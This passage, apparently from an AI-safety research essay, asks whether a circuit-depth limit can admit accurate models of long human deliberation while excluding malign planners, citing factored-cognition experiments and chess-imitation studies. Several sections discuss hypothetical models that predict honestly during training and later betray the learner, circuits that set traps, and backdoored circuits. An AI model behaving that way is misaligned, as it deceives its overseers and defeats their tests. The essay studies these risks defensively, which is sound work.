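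A class that is hard to learn may still be defendable, because the negative result for general circuits relies on a way to disguise the altered circuit as well as on hardness of learning, and the disguise may take more depth than TC⁰ allows. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of depth proportional to log n are efficiently defendable. That class contains TC⁰, so a defence for it would also apply to a single pass of a transformer, at least against triggers chosen at random. A proof that no such defence exists would not settle the question for TC⁰, because the undetectable circuits might all need more than constant depth.

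## What a model of long human deliberation has to compute

A limit that excluded every malign hypothesis would still be useless if it also excluded every accurate model of a person who thinks hard. In early 2016, a few AI safety researchers discussed online what such a model would have to do. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had posted notes on a conversation with Nate Soares, its director. The post probably went up between MIRI's February newsletter, which did not mention it, and the March 5 newsletter, which listed it as new (MIRI, 2016).

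In the notes, Taylor wrote that a machine that predicts planners must do some planning itself, so its builders would probably need to understand planning first. In *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*, Daniel Dewey asked why planners should be special, since people will presumably build predictors for many systems without understanding every part of them.

Taylor answered by paraphrasing Soares. A practical predictor can't simulate a person atom by atom, because that takes too much computation. It might instead infer what the person wants, then use its own planning to find how someone would get it. Recognising objects in a picture is easier, because it needs no long chain of thought and a network with a fixed number of layers can do it.

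Dewey was not persuaded, and argued that a rough model of how a person thinks, far simpler than a model of the whole brain, should predict most of what that person does. A system can learn to predict the weather without being given a special faculty for it, and Dewey saw no reason why planning should be different.

Taylor replied that people use quick pattern recognition to choose a strategy, think the thoughts it calls for, and then use pattern recognition again to choose what to think about next. A system that predicts someone's answer to a complicated mathematics question may also have to break the question into parts. If it chooses unhelpful parts, it will need a huge amount of hardware to reach the same answer. Taylor thought this was clear for a person who thinks for two weeks, but less clear for one who thinks for a minute, because shallow pattern recognition might sometimes be enough.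 Taylor saw no obvious flaw in the argument but was not confident that it holds.

Dewey and Taylor then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Dewey was claiming only that nobody has to build the planning in by hand, and Taylor accepted that a network with a memory could learn to plan without anyone understanding how. A limit on depth applies in either case, because a model that has learned to plan still needs enough depth to carry out the planning.

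Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives a reason to expect human thought to have the structure Taylor described. A brain has a fixed amount of processing power, so people have to choose which reasoning is worth the effort, and they split problems into parts, each with its own goal. A system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end. For example, a computer with a huge table of answers can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. The fastest people need about 50, using memorised sequences and intermediate goals such as finishing one side. A model of a person has to predict those 50 moves, so being able to solve the cube in fewer doesn't necessarily make it a better model.

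Taylor also described how an attempt at an honest model could go wrong if the predictor is very good at planning but mediocre at working out what the person wants. It could predict people's plans well throughout training, then occasionally output a competent plan for the wrong objective. Such a predictor would not be malign in the sense used here, because it does not make good predictions as a means to some goal. Its plan could still be dangerous, and limiting a model to just enough depth to be fairly accurate might make this failure more likely.

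### Recorded and unrecorded thinking

The depth a model needs depends partly on how much of their thinking the person wrote down. Suppose a clerk starts with 2 and repeatedly squares the latest number, divides by 3,233 and writes the remainder on a new line. The notes begin 2, 4, 16, 256, 876, 1,155, 2,029, 1,232. Given the notes up to 876, a model needs one multiplication and one division to predict 1,155. The thousandth line is no harder to predict than the fifth, because each line contains everything the next one depends on.

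If the clerk does the work mentally and writes down only the remainder after 1,000 squarings, the model has to compute that remainder itself, either by doing all 1,000 squarings in sequence or by finding a shortcut. There is a shortcut here because the remainders repeat every twelve steps from 16 onwards, so the answer is 876 again. But if the divisor is the product of two very large secret primes, nobody has published a way to skip most of a long run of squarings without knowing the primes. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this difficulty in 1996 to design puzzles that take a chosen amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel.

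A model that cannot do the squarings can still spread its probability evenly over the possible remainders, 0 to 3,232, which gives a loss of just under 12 bits.

| What the model has to predict | Depth it needs |
|---|---|
| The next line of a full record | enough for the thinking between two lines |
| A conclusion with no record of the steps | up to the whole chain, unless there is a shortcut |
| How often people reach each conclusion | often very little |

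Human writing is rarely as complete as the clerk's notes. A mathematician may look at a page for a day before adding a line, so the next line can depend on a long chain of unrecorded reasoning. Published writing also tends not to follow the order in which the thoughts occurred. A report often gives its main finding in the opening paragraph, so a model that predicts the text word by word has to predict the finding before any of the reasoning has appeared.

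Shortcuts are common, though, because a model only has to reach the same conclusion as the person and can get there by a different route. For example, it can predict how a Rubik's cube will look once someone has solved it without working out their moves. A question may take one person two weeks even though other people have already written down the answer, which a model can store. Shortcuts are least likely when the problem is new and the person's own way of thinking affects the answer.

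A model can sometimes predict that a person will succeed at a task it can't do itself. In the discussion beneath Taylor's post, Paul Christiano gave the example of a model that can predict that people will solve a Sudoku puzzle but can't solve it. A circuit needs very little depth to check a finished grid, because it can test every row, column and box at the same time. The model would then correctly predict that the grid will obey the rules, but could predict little about which numbers will go where.

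Rough predictions of this kind can score well. Suppose people who spend a week on a certain type of decision say yes 70% of the time. A model that always gives yes a probability of 70% loses an average of 0.88 bits more per decision than a perfect model. In a document of several thousand words, that difference would barely affect training. But the 70% is almost no help to someone who wants to know what a careful person would conclude about one new case. The part of the prediction that needs the most depth can therefore affect the score least, even when it is the part the user cares about most.

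### Counting the steps in two weeks of thought

In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard suggested a way to estimate the number of serial steps the brain takes. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and people carry out many complex tasks in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must complete those tasks in fewer than about 100 serial steps. At ten milliseconds per step, the brain would take 100 steps a second, though the true rate could be several times higher.

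| Time spent thinking | Neural steps in sequence |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | 10 |
| One minute | 6,000 |
| One hour | 360,000 |
| Two weeks, at eight hours a day | 40 million |
| Ten years, at eight hours a day | 10.5 billion |

Two weeks at eight hours a day is 112 hours, so Taylor's two cases differ in length by a factor of 6,720. In the same discussion, Christiano mentioned a more cautious rule of thumb, that developers can directly train a network to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, or about ten neural steps. He thought the rule came from Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

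The 6,000 neural steps in a minute and the roughly 5,000 steps in one pass of the 60-layer transformer described earlier are in different units. A neuron can combine thousands of inputs in one step, while a gate combines only two, so adding 10,000 inputs in pairs takes 14 rounds of gates. If we allow one more gate to determine whether the neuron fires, a neural step is equivalent to about 15 gates in sequence. Each layer of the transformer is 86 gates deep, which is equivalent to almost six neural steps. A whole pass would then correspond to about 344 neural steps, or three and a half seconds of thought.

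This conversion could be badly wrong in either direction. Neurons may do complicated calculations in their branches before they fire, in which case a neural step is worth more than 15 gates. But much of what neurons do may be relaying or repeating signals, and each transformer layer works with far more precise numbers than a neuron does. The transformer figure is an upper bound on the depth of its calculation.

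Dewey's point about rough models of thinking applies here too, because a model need not copy a person's neurons. Suppose a good model needs only one gate for each second of the person's thought. Two weeks of thought would still take 403,200 gates in sequence, about 78 times the depth of the 60-layer transformer. If every thought depended on the one before, and no shortcut existed, the transformer could not compute them all in a single pass.

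Most long deliberation is less sequential than that. A person reading 1,000 pages of evidence at two minutes a page takes 33 hours, but a model can read all the pages at once. If it can judge each page separately, it can then combine the judgements in pairs in ten rounds. So the 40 million steps are closer to an upper limit than a requirement. The number of sequential steps needed depends on how often a thought in the second week relies on the result of one in the first, which probably varies a lot between deciding whom to hire and finding a proof.

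### Splitting long thought into short steps

If a single pass is too shallow for two weeks of thought, a designer can divide the thought into short pieces and run the model at least once for each piece. This is called factored cognition. Each bounded step corresponds to the work of a person who handles a small part of the problem without knowing the rest, and written questions and answers carry information between the steps.

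The approach also makes training data easier to collect. Watching someone work for 112 hours gives one example of two-week deliberation but 672 examples of what a person does in ten minutes.

It isn't obvious that difficult thinking can be divided this way. Ought (2018), a research lab, tried it with human volunteers in two ways. One was a game called Relay, in which each player worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes and code for a player who had not seen the puzzle. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, solving four of them.

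That is a poor result, but the test was hard. Each puzzle received an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, and some puzzles of this type take one person hours. Ought noted that some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, and that players could not be confident that the code they took over from strangers was free of bugs, which it sometimes was not. Handovers also took time. One player later recalled spending a whole ten-minute turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. Players made progress more easily when the notes included a small task that made sense without the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

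The other experiments used an app called Mosaic, in which participants broke a question into smaller questions and passed them to each other. Most of the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, and participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way. The sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few of the questions. Ought believed participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged factored cognition neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

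Judging by these figures, dividing the work multiplies the time by about twelve. At that rate, two weeks of thinking would take 24 weeks. Nobody knows whether the factor would stay the same for longer problems, where there is more to pass on, or for a model trained on the handover millions of times.

The lab later turned from solving problems to checking other people's arguments. Ought (2020) describes an experiment with short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. When participants judged claims without supporting arguments, they did no better than chance. With one or two levels of argument, their combined judgements could distinguish some true claims from false ones. But participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the results depended heavily on how the researchers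 combined the judgements.

Evans (2020) announced these results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In a later comment, Wei Dai wrote that they did not seem very conclusive and asked whether more experiments had followed. The experiments show that people can do some useful reasoning in small pieces, but they are far from showing that a group can match one person who thinks for two weeks.

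### Putting the steps back together

In principle, a series of short steps can carry out any computation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote a program called Affable that stores people's answers to small questions and reuses them as rules. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, which can express any computable function. Ought reports that after a person had worked through two small expressions, the stored rules could evaluate every later expression automatically, including those that loop forever. Although each answer took a person only a short time, the assembled system was not guaranteed to stop, as programs in a total language are.

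Planning works in the same way. Each worker, whether a person or a shallow network, can apply one step of the game search from the section on total languages and pass the resulting positions to other workers. Together they can look twenty moves ahead, even though no worker looks more than one move ahead.

How much depth the workers add depends on how the designer connects them. In a relay, 672 turns of ten minutes provide the full 112 hours of serial thought. A tree with twenty levels below the top, where each worker asks two questions, requires more than two million workers, but its longest chain, down the tree and back up, takes only 41 turns, or just under seven hours. A tree is therefore good for work that people can do in parallel, and a relay is better for long chains of dependent thoughts.

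A language model that reasons in writing works like a very fast relay, with each pass handing a token to the next. If one pass is worth three and a half seconds of thought, as in the rough conversion above, two weeks of thought take about 117,000 passes, each producing one token. A token carries fewer than 20 bits back to the first layer, but writing tokens still lets the model do computations too deep for a fixed number of layers, whether it is honest or a malign planner.

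People can read what passes between the steps, but the whole can go wrong even when each step looks harmless. Dewey sketched an argument for trusting a system built from many short-lived copies of a simulated person, each of which reads one page of text and works for a limited time. The argument was that hardly any ordinary page could corrupt a person's values within an hour, so perhaps a large group of copies would stay safe too. Wei Dai replied that the copies would have to pass information to each other to match someone who thinks for days or years, and that one copy could then reach a mistaken philosophical conclusion and persuade the rest. Averaging over many runs would help if such mistakes were random, but not if the person tended toward a particular bad argument.

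Dividing a problem into smaller questions may also mislead people. In a reply to Dewey, the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that a problem can break down into questions that the model does not know how to answer. People cannot always tell a breakdown that gives a wrong answer from one that gives a right answer unless they expand the whole tree of questions. For two weeks of thought, they might have to read all of it.

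In Christiano's method of iterated distillation and amplification, a group of copies of a model works on a problem together, and developers then train a new model to give the group's answer directly. They repeat the process with copies of the new model. This stores the results of long, readable deliberation in a network whose calculations people can't read, much as chess networks store the results of an engine's search. Each pass of the new model still has limited depth, so it can't exactly reproduce the result of every chain of thought, but a good value function may let it plan far ahead without writing out its reasoning.

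### Predicting extended reflection

Some proposals require predicting thought that lasts much longer than two weeks. In an approach Christiano called indirect normativity, a simulated person lives in a virtual environment, thinks for as long as it takes to settle what they value, and then writes a precise description of it. The designer defines the AI system's goal as doing well by that description.

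Rather than run the simulation, the system would treat the outcome of the deliberation as unknown and choose actions that seem good given its rough predictions of that outcome. Christiano assumed that predicting such a process exactly was infeasible. Even ten years of thought would take about 10.5 billion sequential neural steps, and the proposal allows far longer. The system therefore needs to predict only a rough distribution, and a shallow model may be able to do part of this. For example, it could assign a high probability to the person still objecting to torture after a thousand years of thought, without predicting any of the steps in between.

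Another researcher in the discussion doubted that useful guesses would generally be available. Our sense of whether a mathematical statement is true comes from experience with statements that have short proofs or refutations. The outcome of a very long reflection probably has neither, so a predictor trained on shorter problems could do very badly on it. Christiano agreed that no one could expect the best possible predictions. He thought a system could still pursue such a goal as best it could, as a person can, and that it needed to perform very well only on nearer problems, such as gathering resources.

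That reply makes the proposal more practical, but the system must then plan capably in the world while unsure what its plans are ultimately for. If its guesses about the reflection are poor, it will combine good planning with a mediocre grasp of the objective, which is what Taylor worried about.

A model of long deliberation is also much harder to test. Taylor and Soares had agreed that one advantage of short-term predictions of people is that we can check them against what people do and stop trusting the predictors that fail. No one can wait for a thousand years of reflection to finish, so a designer would have to choose a model because it predicts minutes or days of thought well, then rely on it for the rest without further evidence. The other researcher warned that a system that learns such a model from observations could be vulnerable to "simulation warfare", in which simulated agents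 try to influence its conclusions. A malign hypothesis would pass the same tests as an honest model if it predicted honestly for every period anyone can check.

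## Evidence from predicting human players and slow judgements

Online chess servers keep records of millions of human decisions, along with how much time each player had. Researchers can use these records to test whether a network can predict the results of thinking without doing the thinking. A network that answers in one pass has the same depth for a move that took a player one second as for one that took a minute. If it predicts both equally well, either the extra thinking rarely changes the move or the network has learned a shortcut.

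### Imitating players without search

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which is designed to predict the move a human chess player will make, including mistakes. Maia is a family of nine networks, each trained on games by Lichess players in a narrow band of ratings between 1100 and 1999. None of the networks searches through possible future moves. The usual measure of success is move-matching accuracy, the percentage of positions in which the network's top-ranked move is the one the person played.

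Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that Maia matched 51.1% of moves by players rated around 1100 and 53.2% by players rated 1900 to 1999. But the network for that top band seemed to play worse than the people it imitated at every speed except bullet, the fastest form of online chess, where players have little time to plan.

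Maia also has an advantage over the players it learned from, because always picking the most popular move averages out individual players' odd mistakes. The weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the players they learned from for this reason. The network for players rated above 1900 has the same advantage but still plays worse than they do, so it is probably missing something those players do when they have time.

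### Adding a small search

Jacob and colleagues left Maia unchanged and added a small tree search. The search makes 50 trips, called playouts, from the current position into possible continuations. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

```
Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)
```

Q is the average result the search has found after that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability Maia gives to a person playing the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how strongly P influences the search.

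Suppose Maia gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%. The search has tried A nine times, with an average result of 0.2, and B seven times, with an average of 0.5. If c is 2, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.80, so the search tries B again. If c is 10, A scores 3.0 and B scores 2.0, so the search tries A, the more habitual move. The final prediction is the move the search has tried most often.

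| People predicted | No search | Best search setting | Search with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The benefit of search grew with the players' ratings, as expected if stronger players plan more. But when the search was only weakly guided by human habits, it predicted people's moves worse than no search did. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, matched only 35% to 43% of human moves. A model of a person who plans needs to plan in roughly the way that person does, however well it plays.

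Search changed playing strength far more than accuracy. With c set to 2, Maia with search scored 88% against Maia alone. The two measures can differ this much because the chance of a losing mistake accumulates over a game. A player who makes one extra losing mistake every 50 moves on average loses at most two points of accuracy, but has a 55% chance of making at least one such mistake in a 40-move game.

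### Searching longer where people think longer

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would spend on it and the likely result. Its predicted times had a correlation of 0.70 with the times people took.

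One version of Allie searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think for longer, averaging 50 playouts per move. Averaged over all players, search raised move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, although it helped at ratings of 2300 and above. Zhang and colleagues had the different versions play 7,483 games against 2,412 people.

| Version | Rating shown against 1100-rated players | Rating shown against 2500-rated players |
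|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie without search, always playing its top move for a 2500 player | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with 50 playouts on every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with playouts matched to human thinking time | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie was a good match for weak players but about 360 rating points too weak for the strongest, scoring 11% against players rated above 2400. Matching the search to human thinking time added 210 points over a fixed search with the same average computation. The extra playouts therefore seem most useful in positions where strong players stop to think.

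This doesn't prove that the network lacks depth. Zhang and colleagues believe that the supply of human games limits Allie more than the network's size does, and a network trained on more expert games might need less search.

### Better networks and the strongest players

Later networks have improved a lot without search. *Maia-2* (2024) put all skill levels into a single network, which matched 52.0% of moves on Allie's test positions. Monroe and colleagues then used their Chessformer design to build Maia-3, which reached 57.1% on the same positions. Maia-3 is more accurate than Allie with search and has less than a quarter as many parameters. A better network can evidently raise average accuracy more than a small search does, though the average includes many easy moves.

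In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested whether search still adds anything to Maia-3. Matilda takes the 16 moves with the highest probabilities under Maia-3. In at least 99.7% of the positions Carlson checked, these included the move played. Stockfish searches and scores each candidate. A small network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities after comparing them with the scores.

In blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda reduced the prediction loss by 18.5% and raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson trained smaller versions on identical data with and without Stockfish's scores to find out how much of this kind of gain came from search. The scores reduced the loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% for those rated above 3000.

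Below 2800, Matilda's overall gain was less than 1%. Carlson did not run Stockfish on most of those players' blitz positions, so the small gain does not show that search is useless for predicting them. For rapid games, which allow more time, the engine scores covered players rated as low as 2500, and the loss for players rated 2700 to 2800 fell by 6.8%, compared with 0.4% in blitz. But Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games, so some of the rapid improvement may come from adjusting to slower games.

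The benefit was greatest, at 41%, in positions where Maia-3's favourite move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. That figure slightly overstates the value of the search, because selecting cases where people saw the problem favours a predictor that also detects it. Where people went wrong, the engine scores made predictions worse.

Cheating is a problem in this data. Accounts that Lichess labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the raw positions at the highest ratings. Carlson removed these accounts, which left 105 people rated above 3000 in the test. If some of those people secretly used an engine, a predictor with access to Stockfish would look like a good model of human thought.

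The results from Go make this explanation less likely. A similar system, with KataGo in place of Stockfish, reduced the loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before programs could beat the best professionals, and by 2.2% for those from 2025. It made almost no difference for amateurs. However, professionals usually have far more time per game than amateurs playing online, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of skill from that of time.

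### More time on the clock

Jacob and colleagues split their chess results by game speed, which gives the most direct evidence about thinking time. The table covers players rated 1900 to 1999. The time per move assumes 40 moves per player, and some formats add a few seconds to the clock after every move.

| Format | Time per move | No search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 4.5 seconds | 53.0% | 53.9% | 0.8 |
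| 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 6.5 seconds | 54.1% | 55.5% | 1.4 |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 seconds | 53.2% | 54.5% | 1.3 |
| 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 10.5 seconds | 53.1% | 55.1% | 2.0 |
| 10 minutes | 15 seconds | 52.9% | 54.6% | 1.7 |
| 15 minutes + 15 seconds a move | 37.5 seconds | 53.7% | 55.9% | 2.2 |

(Rounding explains why the first gain is not exactly the difference between the two percentages.)

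The accuracy of the network without search stayed between 53% and 54% however much time people had, while the lead of the predictor that searched grew as they had more time. The network's accuracy may have stayed steady because people with more time make fewer random slips, which makes them easier to predict and roughly cancels out the difficulty of predicting their deeper plans. The pattern was similar but weaker for players rated around 1500, where the gain from search rose from 0.2 points in the fastest games to 0.7 in the slowest. There were fewer slow games, and the standard error for the bottom row of the table is about half a point.

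Newer networks take the clock into account. *Otter* (2026) describes one that receives the last 20 moves, the game format and the time remaining. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares a network that receives the clock time with one that doesn't. When players were very short of time, the network without the clock played better than the humans it was imitating, by about 0.15 pawns per move, while the network with the clock was off by just over 0.01.

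In 183,426 positions of this kind, the researchers also ran the second network as if the player had plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell from the human level to 9.0%. A single pass can therefore represent the general effect of time on the quality of play. However, the blunder rate measures only whether the network predicts fewer blunders when a person has more time, which is much easier than predicting the move that person will find.

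### How far people look ahead

If people search only a few moves deep, a shallow network might be able to do the same search. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports that a model that searched one move ahead predicted people's choices in unfamiliar games slightly better than one that searched three moves ahead. The two models did about equally well towards the end of a game, when there are fewer moves to consider.

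Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that planning depth increases with expertise in a version of four-in-a-row. The game is played on a board of four rows and nine columns and has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. The 2023 model repeatedly picks a promising position, evaluates the moves available there and updates its estimates of the earlier moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a closely related model of experts that repeats this cycle 636 times per move, the average estimated from people who had played for hours. This corresponds to a lookahead of about five moves.

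A large enough circuit can search five moves ahead with little depth. There are about 45 million sequences of five moves from an empty board, and a circuit with room for all of them could compare the results in five rounds of choices. But an accurate model of the player must also reproduce the player's oversights, which depend on which positions the player examined. Copying the 636 steps exactly could take more depth than searching all the five-move sequences. If choosing the next position took ten rounds of pairwise comparison, the choices alone would need 6,360 gates in sequence, more than the 5,160 calculated earlier for a 60-layer transformer. A network could probably predict the distribution of a player's mistakes with much less computation, and the 636 steps are part of the fitted model, not something anyone has observed in a player's mind.

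People also vary their lookahead to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* studies a phone game in which players draw a path that collects every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player has to plan up to eight gems ahead. A predictor that assumed the same lookahead everywhere would mispredict players on one kind of puzzle or the other.

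### Judgements that take several minutes

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to study slow thinking outside games. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people estimated which of two quantities was larger, such as the weight of a blue whale or 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, and could search the web.

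Each person gave a probability three times. For the estimates, they answered within 15 seconds, could revise their answer during the next minute, and then had three more minutes for a final judgement. For the political statements, they had 30 seconds, then 90 more, then another six minutes. The predictors had to predict the final probability, and their score was the average squared error, so lower scores are better.

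| Predictor | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Uses other people's judgements of the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The same, with about 97% of slow judgements missing from training | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Knows the truth and assumes people are certain of it | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Knows the truth and people's average confidence | 0.111 | 0.112 |

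Knowing the right answer made predictions worse if the predictor assumed that people were certain of it. For example, if a statement is true and someone gives it a 70% probability, predicting 100% gives a squared error of 0.09, while predicting 50% gives 0.04.

The third row of the table suggests that quick judgements can replace many slow ones in training. Even with very few slow judgements to learn from, the predictor did better than a constant guess. This may be only because the quick and slow judgements were so similar. Evans and colleagues found that extra time improved accuracy less than they had hoped. People could also stop early, so some of the "slow" judgements may have taken 30 seconds.

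They concluded that the data was a poor test for other reasons too. Many people answered only a few questions, which made it hard to separate real differences between people from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of the time to learn which ones people would find difficult. The best predictor used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person, so it could not make useful predictions about a question nobody had answered yet. It could also make its predictions without reproducing anyone's reasoning, because it had access to the answers other people had reached.

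The test included only slow judgements, so the results don't show whether these are harder to predict than fast ones. Evans and colleagues suggested that future projects choose tasks that reward more research, and record the steps people take.

### Minutes of mathematics in a single pass

Ryan Greenblatt instead measured how much human mathematical work a language model can replace when it has to answer immediately. Greenblatt collected 907 fairly easy competition problems. Without writing any reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, solved 45% of them. It solved 51% when the prompt repeated the problem five times, or when the prompt included filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 91%.

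To convert these results into human time, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American mathematics contest. With the repeated prompt, the model had a time horizon of three to four minutes, meaning that it solved about half of the problems estimated to take that long.

Three and a half minutes is 60 times the earlier estimate of three and a half seconds per pass, which was converted from neural steps. The gap suggests that the model has effective shortcuts for this kind of work. A person may need a minute for arithmetic that a network can do largely in parallel or recall from training. The problems contained a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt couldn't rule out that repeats and filler helped only with that.

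Greenblatt estimated that repeats and filler, which add width but no layers, extend the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3, so even tasks that seem sequential can benefit from extra width. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit measurably, although earlier transformers also had the capacity for this extra computation. This fits the distinction between what a network can represent and what training finds.

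One model estimated the human times, and nobody timed people on these problems. Newer models may well have longer horizons. More importantly, the test measures only whether a model gets the right answer. A model of a particular contestant would also have to predict when that person would fail and what wrong answer they would give, which could be easier or harder than solving the problem.

### How error grows with thinking time

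The chess data comes closest to a curve of error against thinking time. For players rated 1900 to 1999, time per move rises about eightfold from the fastest format to the slowest, and the advantage of search grows by 1.4 points, or roughly half a point per doubling of time. Extending this trend to a single decision that took two weeks of eight-hour days would give an advantage of about eight points, but that adds thirteen doublings to the three in the data, and a search of 50 playouts is unlikely to be a fair substitute for two weeks of thought.

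Slow chess games would be an obvious source of more data. Zhang and colleagues left them to future work because most online games are fast. The searchless networks surveyed in *Beyond Search-Imitation* have also not been tested at classical speeds, where a game can last for hours. In correspondence chess, players can take days over one move, but many consult databases or engines, so their moves would not reflect human thought alone.

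Another missing figure is how often players would choose the same move if they saw a position again. Maia-3 fails to match about 43% of moves, but part of that error may come from players' inconsistency, which no predictor can remove. If people become more consistent when they think for longer, the gap between the network and the best possible predictor could grow even while the network's accuracy stays at 53%. Researchers could measure consistency by giving players the same positions again some weeks later, with either ten seconds or ten minutes to choose.

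None of these studies varied depth alone. Search adds sequential steps, but it also adds computation and, in Matilda's case, the knowledge stored in Stockfish. A cleaner experiment would train networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers on the same human games, then compare their errors on quick and slow decisions by the same players. If the shallower networks did worse mainly on the slow decisions, lack of depth would be the likely cause.

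## Whether one limit can admit models of people and exclude planners

A depth limit can meet both demands only if accurate models of people fit under it and dangerous planners do not. Suppose every prediction is a yes or a no, and circuit size has some practical limit. Let M be the smallest depth at which the class contains a hypothesis that predicts people well enough, and P the smallest depth at which it contains a dangerous planner. A deeper class includes everything in a shallower one, so a depth limit works only if it is at least M and less than P, which is impossible unless M is less than P.

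### How wide the gap can be

M depends on how much error the designer accepts. Suppose a shallow model predicts 99% of decisions as well as any model could, and loses 0.88 bits more than a perfect model on each of the other 1%, as the constant guess of 70% did in the earlier example. Its average extra loss is less than 0.009 bits per decision. A designer who accepts 0.01 bits can set M to this model's depth, but a designer who needs good predictions on the other 1% has to set it higher.

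P can't be smaller than M if the dangerous planner is a malign hypothesis, because it has to predict well enough for the learner to choose it. The construction used earlier for a stored condition also gives an upper bound. An honest predictor of depth M runs beside a part of depth A, which decides whether this is the moment to betray the learner, and one more gate can reverse the prediction. If the size limit leaves room for both parts, then

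```
M ≤ P ≤ max(M, A) + 1
```

If A, the depth needed to decide when to betray someone, is no greater than M, the depth needed to predict people, then the only limit that could work is M itself. A limit one layer higher would admit the planner. The range of workable limits is wider only if A exceeds M, and a stored condition of 1,000 bits falls far short of that because its A is only eleven.

A planner that works out for itself when to act needs a larger A, but the human data makes it hard for A to exceed M. That data includes spies, fraudsters and poker players. To predict when a spy will act, a model may have to work out when the spy would judge it safe to act. The part of the circuit that works this out is no deeper than the whole circuit, so it fits under the same limit. If that part plans about as well as the spy, then A is at most M for any betrayal that a spy could plan.

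It also takes little effort to turn a model of people into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that puts a goal into a language model's input at every turn. The model then outputs a sample of what a person with that goal would write, and the program can act on it.

A model might predict what spies do from surface patterns, without planning. That would lower M, but the model would be less reliable when a spy did something new.

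### A circuit that predicts an adversary

In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts a person could be a daemon. A forum comment offered a counterexample in which we play a series of games against an opponent and train a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. The circuit then contains an adversarial agent, but this alone proves little, because we asked for a model of an adversary.

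The comment therefore adds that the later games differ from the training games and that the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent imitates a player who looks for a strategy whose best response can itself be beaten badly. In rock paper scissors, for example, the opponent could play rock until we learn to play paper, then switch to scissors. According to the comment, the smallest circuit that predicts the training games contains the player who sets this trap, so we win during training and lose afterwards.

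In rock paper scissors, a circuit that always predicts rock would be smaller and would contain no trap. All the deception would come from the real opponent. The counterexample needs games so varied that nobody can predict the bait without working out the trap. In such games, any limit that stops the circuit from planning the trap also stops it from predicting the opponent's moves.

Someone else raised a similar problem, using Christiano as the person to predict. Christiano might try to recognise whether a question could have come from the training data. A smaller circuit could leave out this habit if it never affected his answers. But if Christiano's mind works like a neural network, the parts that produce the habit may also contribute to other answers, and removing them would make the predictions worse.

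### Containing a planner without obeying it

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, accept that a good imitator of people may contain a planner, but argue that the planner would not control the imitator. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. In their example, the subroutine plans how to get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. It outputs a list of keystrokes, which have no effect unless something types them, and the imitator uses the list only to predict what a person would type.

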